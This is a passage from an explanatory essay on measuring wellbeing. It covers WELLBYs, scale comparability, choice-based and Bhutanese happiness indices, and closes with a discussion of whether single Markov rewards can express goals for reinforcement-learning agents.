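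A hedonist would object that the life satisfaction question doesn't ask how people feel. Many analysts prefer it for this reason, because people who answer it can consider both their emotions and how their lives compare with their goals and with what others have achieved. Suppose two sisters feel equally good throughout the year, even after counting any pain of disappointment. One had hoped to become a concert pianist and scores her life 5, while the other scores hers 8. A hedonist would say that the sisters are equally well off, but an official who used WELLBYs would value the difference between their scores at £39,000 a year.

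Unemployment shows that this can matter in practice. Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked employed and unemployed people about their lives as a whole and about how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less. But people with jobs spent a large part of the day working, which they didn't enjoy much, and when the researchers weighted each activity by its length, the two groups felt about equally good on average. If that holds for the youth programme, a hedonist should give little or no credit for the 0.46 points that come from having a job.

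The life satisfaction question can also miss pleasures such as a trip to the cinema, which may be fun without changing how people rate their lives. HM Treasury suggests using measures of momentary feeling in such cases. The Office for National Statistics asks people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, but HM Treasury recommends no standard way to convert the answers into money.

A hedonist can therefore use life satisfaction only as a proxy. It is likely to be a good proxy when a policy changes satisfaction by changing how people feel, as treatment for depression does. It is a poor one when a policy mostly changes what people expect from life, or when people's answers about their satisfaction rest on remembered utility that neglects duration. Kahneman came to suspect that most people think a good life is one that satisfies the person living it. Anyone who thinks this has less reason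 to worry about the difference between satisfaction and how people feel.

Valuations based on life satisfaction also differ from what people say they would pay. Anglian Water commissioned research on its customers' experience of flooding. Sewage flooding inside a home cost £145,220 per property when valued in WELLBYs, compared with £101,500 in a survey of what customers would pay to avoid it. HM Treasury points out that the WELLBY figure comes from people whose homes had flooded, while the survey figure comes from people imagining a small change in risk. This is a reason to prefer the WELLBY figure if people are bad at predicting how much a flood would upset them, but it doesn't show that the figure measures felt happiness.

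### One person's seven and another's

Adding WELLBYs across people assumes that a point means the same for each of them. Suppose true happiness ran from 0 to 100, and two people each rose from 50 to 70. Beth uses the ends of the 0-to-10 survey scale for the worst and best lives anyone could have, so her answer goes from 5 to 7. Amir uses them for the worst and best times he has known, which were 30 and 80 on the true scale, so his answer goes from 4 to 8. A policy that helped both equally in this way would be credited with two WELLBYs a year for Beth and four for Amir.

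Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing each person's answers before and after a policy. If Amir always answered one point lower than Beth at the same level of happiness, that difference would cancel out. In the example, some difference would remain because he also stretches the scale. If stretchers and compressors are equally common in every group that a policy might help, the errors tend to balance out when policies are compared. But if older people compress the scale more than younger people do, for example, policies for the old would look less effective than they are.

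People can also change how they use the scale. If someone becomes disabled and two years later reports the same satisfaction as before, her satisfaction may have recovered, or she may now be using 10 to mean the best life she could have with her disability. The rating alone doesn't show which. The economist Mark Fabian calls the second possibility scale norming, and argued in 2022 that it undermines the use of life satisfaction for judging welfare.

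### Unequal steps

Even if everybody used the scale in the same way, its steps might be unequal. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of wellbeing typically assume that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. If the lower step were twice as large, a policy that moved people from 3 to 4 should count twice as much as one that moved the same number of people from 7 to 8.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that converting reported scores to a different scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. For example, if the two residents of one village score 2 and 9, their mean is 5.5, and they seem happier on average than the two residents of another village, who both score 5. But if true happiness is the square root of the reported score, the first village has values of 1.41 and 3, with a mean of 2.21,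 and the second has a mean of 2.24. The second village is now happier on average, although nobody's answer has changed and higher answers still mean more happiness.

The result depends on the relative sizes of the steps. Three steps separate 2 from 5, and four separate 5 from 9. If all steps are equal, the resident with 9 is further from 5 than the resident with 2 is. If the three lower steps together represent a larger difference in satisfaction than the four upper ones, the resident with 2 is further from 5. If the first village had scores of 6 and 9, changing the sizes of the steps could not reverse the ranking, because both of its residents would be above both residents of the second village.

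Something similar applies to regressions, which researchers use to estimate how satisfaction differs with one circumstance, such as unemployment, when others stay the same. Kaiser and Lepinteur explain that one can divide the scale at each possible point and check whether unemployed people are more likely to fall below it. If they are at every point, unequal steps can't make unemployment appear to raise satisfaction. If they are more likely to fall below some points but less likely to fall below others, some way of stretching the scale will reverse the result.

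Bond and Lang went further, concluding that some set of assumptions could reverse virtually any finding from such scales. Part of the reason is that people who give the same answer may not be equally satisfied. The unemployed people who answer 7 might all be just above 6.5 and the employed ones just below 7.5, and the survey would not show it. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their satisfaction on both a continuous scale and one with whole numbers, and found little sign of this problem because the regression results were nearly identical.

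### Why people might use the scale alike

In a 2020 working paper, the philosopher Michael Plant defended the view that answers on such scales are "cardinally comparable", which means a one-point difference represents the same amount of happiness anywhere on the scale and for anyone. This is true only if happiness comes in amounts, people's answers rise in equal steps with it, each person keeps the same end points over time, and different people share those end points.

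Plant argues that people answering a survey are trying to be understood. Nobody tells them what a 7 means, so they have to guess how others will interpret it. He compares them to two people who have to meet in a city without having agreed on a place, and who each go where they expect the other to go. The obvious interpretation of a numerical scale is that its ends are the lowest and highest levels possible and its steps are equal. If most people settle on that interpretation, their answers are comparable. Their interpretations needn't match exactly, because random differences tend to cancel out in large groups.

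This account plausibly explains why a scale labelled with numbers would have roughly equal steps, since equal spacing is an obvious rule that anyone can apply. It is less convincing about the end points, because nobody has experienced the best possible life, and people with different experiences may imagine different ones. Plant presents the defence as tentative and open to testing.

### Ten gaps on a slider

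Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the equal-steps part directly. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders along a line until the gaps between the sliders matched how far apart they had understood the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Participants also had to reproduce an uneven arrangement to show they understood the task.

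The researchers measured how uneven each person's scale was by dividing the standard deviation of the ten gaps by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means all the gaps are equal, and a score of 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the checks, after corrections for low effort and for people who said they had meant to space the sliders equally. About 36 per cent had meant to do so, and very few people scored above 0.5.

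Other methods gave similar results. For example, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then report their actual height. Comparing the average height at each rating gave a score of about 0.14. The same comparison for weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from equal steps mild, and treat scores of 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range. The evidence gives Plant considerable support, since the most common single interpretation was the one he predicted. But sliders left in their random starting positions would have scored only about 0.3 on average, so 0.17 is not negligible. A little unevenness can also change a close comparison. The square-root rule scores about 0.25, outside the plausible range, but a scale scoring just 0.04 could make the two villages come out equal.

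### Seventy-three papers

To find out how much this matters for published research, Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for studies of life satisfaction and similar measures in 30 leading economics journals from 2010 to May 2025. They found 97 suitable papers, and could obtain the data and reproduce the results for 73. These contained 1,610 regressions and 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they calculated the least uneven scale that would reverse its sign.

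Plausible scales could reverse about 25 per cent of the signs. If the answers are only ordinal, so any spacing between them is allowed, the share rises to about 60 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), put these shares at about 20 and 60 per cent.

The figure of 25 per cent makes the literature look less reliable than it is. Over 80 per cent of the estimates were for background variables, such as age or marital status, that the original authors had included in their calculations but hadn't reported. Many were so close to zero that their signs meant little. Plausible scales could reverse almost none of the estimates that the original authors discussed and found statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Estimates from natural experiments were also harder to reverse than others.

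Statistical significance was more fragile. About 85 per cent of the estimates with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance on a plausible scale. Those with *p*-values below 0.001 hardly ever did, even when any spacing was allowed.

Rejecting all findings about life satisfaction because the scale is ordinal therefore goes too far. Scales for trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences, which economists use more readily, proved at least as vulnerable. For 41 per cent of the wellbeing estimates in the five most prestigious journals, some spacing of the scale's points could reverse the result. The share was between 44 and 58 per cent for the other subjects.

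### When only the exchange rate changes

Someone who has to weigh unemployment against income needs to know how much income would make up for being unemployed. That amount is much less certain than the fact that unemployment is bad and income is good.

Nine of the replicated papers included both unemployment and household income. On average, with equal steps, being unemployed lowered satisfaction by 0.39 standard deviations, and each unit of log income raised it by 0.16. The first number divided by the second gives the exchange rate, in units of log income. When Kaiser and Lepinteur allowed for plausible departures from equal steps, the average ratio could be anything from about 2 to about 5. With any spacing allowed, it ran from 1 to 10. (The 2025 version had reported that such ratios could vary by a factor of ten even on plausible scales.)

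Because the ratio is in logarithms, someone's income would have to be about 7 times as high to make up for unemployment at a ratio of 2, and about 148 times as high at a ratio of 5. The second number shouldn't be taken literally, but a method that can produce either is a poor guide to compensation.

The ratio was steadier in a survey of 1.2 million Americans. Assuming equal steps between points on the scale, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to compensate for being unemployed. Plausibly uneven steps gave figures from $186,000 to $312,000. This range is more useful, but still wide for anyone who needs a single figure.

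This can affect a decision. Suppose a government can either find jobs for 100 people or raise the incomes of 3,500 people by 10 per cent, leaving aside the pay from the jobs. A 10 per cent rise is about 0.095 units of log income. If the ratio is 2, the 100 jobs are worth as much as raises for about 2,100 people, so the government should choose the raises. If it is 5, they are worth as much as raises for about 5,250 people, so the government should choose the jobs. Both policies have positive effects on every scale considered here, so a researcher who checked only the signs would miss the change in which policy is better.

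Testing a range of prices for the WELLBY doesn't reveal this problem. Changing £13,000 to £10,000 or £16,000 multiplies the value of every point by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking of two policies that cost the same and produce only WELLBYs as benefits. Unequal steps between points on the scale can change that ranking. A larger survey wouldn't help much either, because asking more people the same question leaves the size of the steps just as uncertain.

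Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend reporting the range of ratios that plausible scales allow, and provide software for calculating it. If one policy is better throughout the range, that result doesn't depend on assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. Otherwise, somebody has to choose a ratio, because the survey data don't determine it. The government faces this choice, and so does anyone who sets the weights in a measure of happiness.

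### More than one measure

Polly Mitchell and Anna Alexandrova, philosophers who study the science of wellbeing, object to relying on any single measure. In *Well-Being and Pluralism* (2021), they argue that researchers have good reasons to use many different measures, because what they need to know about people's wellbeing depends on who those people are and why they are being asked. A hospital that wants to help people with chronic pain may need to know whether they can sleep and see their friends. If either improved, the patients' answers to a general question about life satisfaction might hardly change, or might change only because they had lowered their expectations.

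A finance ministry has to compare hospitals with schools and roads. If each department uses a measure suited to its own work, somebody still has to weigh better sleep against better education, and may do so without saying how. Using the WELLBY at least makes the weighting public. This is a good argument for having a common measure, but a weaker one for letting it alone settle the comparison. HM Treasury allows officials to use mental health scales or measures of momentary feelings where they suit the policy better.

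A hedonist can accept much of Mitchell and Alexandrova's case without becoming a pluralist about value. If felt happiness is the only good and no survey question measures it well, then answers about satisfaction, yesterday's mood, sleep and pain can all be evidence of it. She can be more confident that a policy makes people happier when these answers agree. If they disagree, as they do about unemployment, she can ask which is closest to how people feel, but an official who had only the WELLBY would not see the disagreement.

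## Two indices that combine many aspects of life

An official who measures sleep, mood, health and friendship separately can see where a policy helps and where it harms, but she needs weights to say whether people are better off overall. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a 2012 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues proposed taking those weights from people's own choices. The designers of Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index chose the weights themselves and also decided how much of each thing is enough.

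### Taking weights from choices

Economists measure a household's total consumption by adding up different goods, such as rice and train rides, using market prices as weights. In theory, this works because someone who has divided her budget as well as she can values an extra unit of each good in proportion to its price. If a train ride costs three times as much as a bag of rice, one more ride is worth three times as much to her as one more bag.

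Nobody sells health or a good relationship with one's family, so these have no prices. Benjamin and colleagues therefore wanted to estimate marginal utilities directly. The marginal utility of an aspect of life is how much better off a person becomes with a little more of it when everything else stays the same. "Better off" here means higher in the person's own preferences, which makes it closer to decision utility than to pleasure. The index then changes as follows, with the sum covering every aspect:

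change in index = Σ (marginal utility of the aspect × change in the aspect)

The researchers searched works of philosophy, psychology and economics and listed 136 aspects. Of these, 113 concern a person's own life, and 23 concern society, such as equality of opportunity. In December 2011 they ran an online survey, and their main results use the answers of 4,608 American adults. (They left out people who finished in under eight minutes, whose answers seemed much less careful.)

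Each person made 30 hypothetical choices, including 11 personal decisions that provided the main estimates. Each choice had two options with different consequences over the next four years. For example, one might be "much higher" on health and the other "much higher" on financial security. The options differed on two, three, four or six randomly chosen aspects, and respondents had to imagine that everything else was equal. They answered on a six-point scale from much preferring one option to much preferring the other.

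If people usually prefer the option with better health, whatever else it involves, health should get a large weight. The researchers used a regression to separate the influence of each aspect. The coefficient for health was 0.42, which means that moving a large health advantage from one option to the other shifted the average answer by 42 per cent of the scale. The coefficients are estimates of relative marginal utility, so only the ratios between them matter.

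| Aspect of one's own life | Weight | Rank out of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Happiness of one's family | 0.43 | 2 |
| Health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good person and living by one's values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Quality of family relationships | 0.37 | 5 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 6 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 11 |
| How happy one feels | 0.26 | 39 |
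| Freedom from pain | 0.24 | 49 |
| Amount of pleasure | 0.20 | 73 |
| Social status | −0.06 | 112 |
| Power over other people | −0.09 | 113 |

Ranks in the middle of the list are unreliable because most of the weights have a standard error of about 0.017. Freedom from pain could easily swap places with how happy one feels, but the gap between health and felt happiness is too large to be due to chance. In another set of questions, people imagined voting on national policies. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest weight there, at 0.39, compared with 0.18 for economic growth.

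Suppose a woman is offered a job that would raise her financial security by two points and lower both her health and how happy she feels by one point each. The index would change by 2 × 0.34 − 0.42 − 0.26 = 0, so by this measure she would be as well off as before. The weights also imply that one point of health is worth about 1.6 points of felt happiness.

This calculation assumes that a point means the same for each aspect, which the survey supports only roughly. Respondents saw the words "slightly", "somewhat" and "much", and a slight advantage influenced their choices about three-quarters as much as a large one. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may have paid more attention to which option was better on an aspect than to how much better it was. The weights are therefore better evidence of which aspects people care about than of how much of one aspect would make up for a given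 loss of another.

### When the weights stop applying

The weights apply to small changes from a person's present situation. Someone who is often ill may be willing to give up a social life for slightly better health, but once she was well, she would give up less of it for further improvements. Benjamin and colleagues expect governments to repeat the choice survey regularly, just as statisticians collect new prices.

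If people prefer balanced combinations to lopsided ones, the old weights exaggerate the value of large gains and understate the harm of large losses. If the index falls after a large change, the person must therefore still be worse off, but if it rises, she may be better or worse off.

People also differ in the trade-offs they would make. Benjamin and colleagues combined everyone's answers, which is justified in theory only if everyone has the same relative marginal utilities. For personal decisions, the weights were fairly similar across groups, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. But people who attended religious services at least monthly ranked a sense of purpose 9th, while others ranked it 72nd. When voting on policies, liberals ranked the condition of animals and the environment 1st and conservatives ranked it 113th. An average of their weights would represent neither group well, and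 the researchers advise governments against pooling everyone's answers as the study did.

An index can double count when the aspects on its list overlap. Being satisfied with one's life and feeling that one's activities are worthwhile have weights of 0.31 and 0.28, but they may partly be the same thing. To check, researchers could offer people an increase in both at once. If people valued the combination at only 0.45 (an invented figure) instead of 0.59, the sum of the two weights, the aspects would overlap, and an index that included both would count part of the improvement twice.

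A government that can ask only a few questions could use a shorter index that predicts the full one as closely as possible. Its weights would no longer be marginal utilities, because some questions would also stand in for the omitted ones. If people who sleep well also tend to have less stress, and the survey leaves out stress, sleep gets extra weight. That works only while sleep and stress keep changing together. If the government handed out sleeping pills, people might sleep better but be just as stressed, and the short index would overstate the benefit. Benjamin and colleagues recommend going back to the full list every few rounds to re-estimate the weights.

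The index also requires data on how much of each aspect people have. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) later gave about 3,350 people calibration questions, designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people answer such a question differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Scale use differed substantially between people, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics. The researchers distinguish habits that affect all of a person's answers from habits specific to one aspect. The second kind is a particular problem for an index, because someone who rates only her health generously will seem healthier, relative to the other aspects of her life, than she is.

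Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people which parts of life they had considered when answering questions about happiness and life satisfaction, over what period, and whether they had included other people's welfare. The replies differed from what researchers usually assume and varied between questions and between social groups. Small changes in wording brought people's interpretations closer to the intended ones. How people interpret questions also affects the choice of aspects, because whether two questions overlap depends on what people think each one covers.

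### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan's government has used the idea of Gross National Happiness since the 1970s. Its index covers nine domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. Each domain has two to four indicators, 33 in all. The indicators for time use are work and sleep, and those for living standards are income, assets and housing. Others reflect life in Bhutan, such as crop damage by wild animals and the importance of Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette.

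The method comes from a way of measuring poverty developed by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. Alkire (2022) explains that it uses two kinds of threshold. A sufficiency threshold sets how much of an indicator is enough, and a person either reaches it or does not. The designers then add up the weights of the indicators in which she has enough and use further thresholds to place her in one of four groups. In 2022 the groups were as follows:

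| Group | Weighted share of indicators with enough | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy | 77% or more | 9.5% |
| Extensively happy | 66% to under 77% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy | 50% to under 66% | 45.5% |
| Unhappy | Under 50% | 6.4% |

The index treats the top two groups as happy and everyone else as not yet happy. Its formula is

GNH = share of people who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × their average sufficiency)

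In the 2022 survey of 11,052 people, 48.08 per cent were happy, and the others had enough in 57.89 per cent of the weighted indicators on average. The GNH Index was therefore 0.4808 + 0.5192 × 0.5789 = 0.781, the latest published value (Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*). It was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015, according to OPHI (2023), an Oxford research centre that works on the index.

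Consider an invented household of two farmers, Pema and Dorji. The index scores people one at a time, but income, assets and housing belong to the household, so the couple get the same result for those three indicators. If Dorji kept all the money for himself, Pema would still get credit for it. Suppose that Pema has enough in the following indicators and that all indicators within a domain count equally. (In the real index, objective indicators count for more than subjective ones, according to OPHI's *Gross National Happiness*.)

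| Domain | Indicators in which Pema has enough | Share of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Health | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Education | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Time use | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Culture | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Governance | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Community | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Ecology | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Living standards | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The nine domains have equal weights, so Pema's sufficiency is 5.92 ÷ 9, or 65.7 per cent. She is narrowly happy, and she contributes 0.657 to the national average. If she learns to read, she will have enough in one more education indicator, and her sufficiency will rise to 68.5 per cent. That is above the 66 per cent threshold, so she will count as happy and her contribution will jump to 1. If a neighbour with a sufficiency of 40 per cent learned to read instead, the neighbour's contribution would rise by only 0.028. A government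 that wanted to raise the index cheaply would therefore teach Pema first, because teaching her raises it about 12 times as much. After that, nothing that happens to Pema affects the index unless her sufficiency falls below 66 per cent.

The first version of the index, in 2008, counted people as happy only if they had enough in all 72 of its indicators, and nobody in Bhutan did. In a foreword to *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023), Foster defends the lower requirement by arguing that people have different preferences and circumstances, so they don't need everything on the list. This is a good reason not to require 100 per cent, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 66 per cent rather than 60 or 70.

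### Choosers and designers

The designers of Bhutan's index wanted to do more than measure how well people's lives are going. Ura, Alkire and colleagues explain in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* that they selected the nine domains on normative grounds and consulted officials and citizens about the indicators. They preferred objective indicators that policy can change, so that ministries would see their work reflected in the index. For example, the index includes access to electricity, which was a priority in the government's five-year plan. This makes the index useful for managing ministries, but how easily a government can change something has little to do with how much it contributes to a good life.

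Designers can also set an exchange rate without meaning to. If indicators within a domain count equally, sleep is worth half of a domain, because time use has only two indicators, while mental health is worth a quarter of one, so sleep counts twice as much as mental health. The American respondents gave mental health and emotional stability a weight of 0.34 and quality of sleep a weight of 0.19, so for them mental health counted nearly twice as much as sleep. Bhutanese people might choose differently, and having enough sleep isn't quite the same as sleeping well. Still, the number of indicators in a domain isn't good evidence of what people value.

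Thresholds create a larger difference between the two methods. In the choice-based index, any increase in something with a positive weight raises the index. In Bhutan's index, a change in a family's income affects its score only if the income crosses the threshold, so a poor family's income can double, or a rich family's can halve, without any effect.

Fixed weights do make it easier to tell whether Bhutan has made progress. If it re-estimated its weights from choices before every survey, the index could rise because people's priorities had changed, even if nothing else about their lives had.

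Taking weights from people's choices also leaves a lot to the researchers, because they decide which dimensions are on the list. Van Loon and Decancq (2022), in *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, used a related method with 800 older people in Flanders. Their list had six dimensions: health, income, social relations, leisure, engaging activities and religion. It left out freedom and safety, so these got no weight, however much the participants cared about them.

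The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have warned that if governments use such indices to make policy, politicians may pick the questions and weights that suit them, and citizens may answer dishonestly to influence the result. Benjamin and colleagues think standard procedures would make it much harder for politicians to manipulate the index, just as such procedures do for unemployment figures. These procedures would not remove the incentive to neglect whatever the index leaves out.

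### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Even after someone has chosen the aspects and their weights, they can combine the scores in different ways. Suppose two people rate their health and their friendships from 0 to 10. One rates both 5, and the other rates health 9 and friendships 1.

| Rule | Health 5, friendship 5 | Health 9, friendship 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 3 |
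| Minimum | 5 | 1 |

Adding the scores treats health and friendship as perfect substitutes, so a one-point gain in health always makes up for a one-point loss in friendship, even for someone with almost no friends.

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It lets a gain in one aspect make up for a loss in the other, at a rate that depends on how much of each a person has. If health and friendship are both 5, a small gain in one offsets an equal loss in the other. If health is 9 and friendship is 1, a small gain in friendship is worth nine times as much as an equal gain in health. With friendship at 1, health would have to reach 25, on a scale that went that high, to match a person with 5 for both. If friendship were 0, the geometric mean would be 0 however high health was.

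The minimum allows no substitution. The person with 9 and 1 gets a score of 1, and better health cannot raise it.

If the geometric mean is the right rule, this example also shows how a choice-based index can be wrong after a large change. A survey of someone at 5 and 5 would give health and friendship equal weights. If she then moved to 10 and 1, an index with those weights would rise, because the sum would go from 10 to 11. But the geometric mean would fall from 5 to about 3.2, so she would be much worse off.

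The rules also require different things of the scales. Changing the size of the points for one aspect can change which sum is larger, as with the two afternoons, but not which geometric mean is larger, because all the geometric means rise or fall by the same proportion. The geometric mean does need a true zero. It ranks health 1 and friendship 9 slightly above health 2 and friendship 4, but adding two points to both friendship scores reverses the order. The minimum makes sense only if the same score represents the same level of achievement in health and in friendship.

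Bhutan's method can favour either person, depending on the sufficiency thresholds. If the threshold is 4 for each aspect, the person with 5 and 5 has enough of both, while the person with 9 and 1 has enough of only one. If the threshold is 6, the method favours the person with 9 and 1, who still has enough of one aspect, while the person with 5 and 5 has enough of neither. The 2008 requirement of sufficiency in all 72 indicators was close to the minimum rule, since a single shortfall stopped someone from counting as happy.

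A hedonist could partly settle the choice of rule by observation. For her, health and friendship matter only because of how they make people feel, so she can check whether healthy people with no friends are miserable. A pluralist who thinks that health and friendship are good in themselves must instead judge how much good health is worth in a lonely life.

### Giving up happiness for other things

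The American respondents gave health, family and morality more weight than how happy they felt. They were supposed to treat everything that an option didn't mention as equal, so when neither option mentioned happiness, those who chose the one that made them a better person had some reason other than feeling happier. If people cared only about their own happiness, being a good person would have had a weight of zero in those choices, but its weight was 0.40. A pluralist can take this as evidence that happiness is not the only thing that is good in itself.

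A hedonist may doubt that people followed the instruction. It is hard to imagine four years of better health without extra happiness, so some of the weight people gave to health may come from the happiness they expected it to bring. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the instruction was difficult to follow, especially when an option changed something as broad as overall well-being.

She can also point out that hedonism doesn't require anyone to be selfish. A father who would give up some of his own happiness to make his family happier may be increasing total happiness, so the high weight on the happiness of one's family fits hedonism well. The weight on being a good person is harder to explain this way, unless people were mainly thinking of the good they would do for others.

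The hedonist's most general reply is that people do not always choose what is good for them. Benjamin and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people systematically mispredict what will make them happy, and most of the students in the cold-water experiment chose the trial with more pain. Hypothetical choices may also reflect the people respondents would like to be. Social status and power had negative weights, although much other research suggests that people care a great deal about status. The researchers suspect that respondents reported the preferences they wanted to have, or left out the less admirable ones. They add that such preferences may be a better guide to welfare than those behind everyday behaviour, but the hedonist can disagree. A woman may sincerely want to keep a promise that requires great sacrifice, and may be right to keep it, yet still be worse off as a result.

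This reply weakens the pluralist's argument, but it also limits how a hedonist can use people's choices. If choices are too unreliable to show that morality is good for people, they are also a doubtful source of exchange rates between pleasures and pains. Mill relied on experienced people's preferences to set those rates. A hedonist who wants to keep Mill's method needs an independent reason to trust people's choices between pleasures but not their choices between pleasure and other things. One possible reason is that people know more about their own feelings than about what is good in itself, though the fact that they mispredict their happiness counts against it.

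Another kind of monist can accept the weights as they are. *Determinants of Well-Being* describes a view common in welfare economics, that a person's well-being depends only on whether she gets what she prefers, whatever that is. Health and morality are then components of a single good, because both are good for her only insofar as she prefers them. One difficulty is that people's preferences can adapt to their circumstances, so someone with very little may come to want very little. But the preference view is consistent with people's willingness to trade happiness for other things, so such willingness is at most evidence against hedonism, not against monism in general.

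It is harder to tell whether Bhutan's index measures one good or several. Ura, Alkire and Zangmo, in *World Happiness Report*, say that happiness itself has several dimensions and is not only a matter of how people feel. But if literacy and safe neighbourhoods are each good for different reasons, the index measures several goods under one name, as Mason warned can happen with "well-being".

Benjamin and colleagues note that anyone who equates welfare with life satisfaction could change the choice survey to ask people which option would leave them more satisfied, instead of which they prefer. A hedonist could ask which option would make them feel happier, which would produce weights for how much happiness people expect from each aspect of life. If being a good person had a weight of 0.40 in people's choices but only 0.10 in their predictions of happiness, most of its appeal would have to come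 from something other than the happiness they expect from it. The predictions could be wrong, so the hedonist would also need to ask people how they feel after their circumstances change.

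## One reward number for an artificial agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has only its reward to guide it, whereas a government that publishes an index of wellbeing can still reject the option that would raise the index most. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training changes the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Designers often use a discount factor below 1 to make later rewards count for less. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step.

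### The reward hypothesis

Winning at Go is easy to write as a number. In his reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that pursuing any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. If he is right, someone who wants an agent to make people happy only has to find the right rewards. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

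Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave the hypothesis a precise meaning and worked out when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. Four of their five conditions come from the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

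- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if a gamble between A and some third thing is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

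Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that preferred gambles always have higher expected utility. The utilities form an interval scale, so choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of differences in utility, which a simple ranking doesn't.

With these four conditions, a designer could already reward the agent at each step by the change in the utility of its whole history. But that reward might depend on everything that had ever happened. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we put the same step *t* in front of two histories. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor γ(*t*), between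 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are rewards *r* and discount factors γ such that

utility of (*t*, then history *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × utility of *h*

When the factor is always 1, this is close to the separability axiom for adding up moments of pleasure, and it has the same difficulty with John, who enjoys football before a beer and hates it afterwards. He prefers football to a rest if he hasn't had the beer, but prefers the rest if he has, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. If an agent observes only John's current activity, no single reward for football can be correct. If it also observes whether he has been drinking, it can have different rewards for football sober and football after a beer, which solves the problem.

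Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who sets goals for a separate agent. The designer's preferences are then over histories of what the designer observes. This matters if the goal is somebody's happiness, because the designer may observe the same history whether the person is content or miserable. The theorem can provide a reward for histories in which the person looks content, but that reward is a proxy for the person's happiness.

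### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A year earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had shown that some simple tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In their setup, a designer must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of specification, they proved that no Markov reward works for some tasks in some environments. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot observes only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

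A household version of another of their examples shows why. Suppose an assistant chooses music or silence each morning and each evening, and its owner wants music exactly once a day. There are four rewards to set:

| | Music | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | *a* | *b* |
| Evening | *c* | *d* |

The two good days total *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The two bad days, with music twice or not at all, total *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair sums to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the good days cannot both score higher than both of the bad ones. Discounting the evening doesn't change this, since it only rescales *c* and *d*.

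Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method for finding a reward if one exists, but it requires a description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may be unable to specify one.

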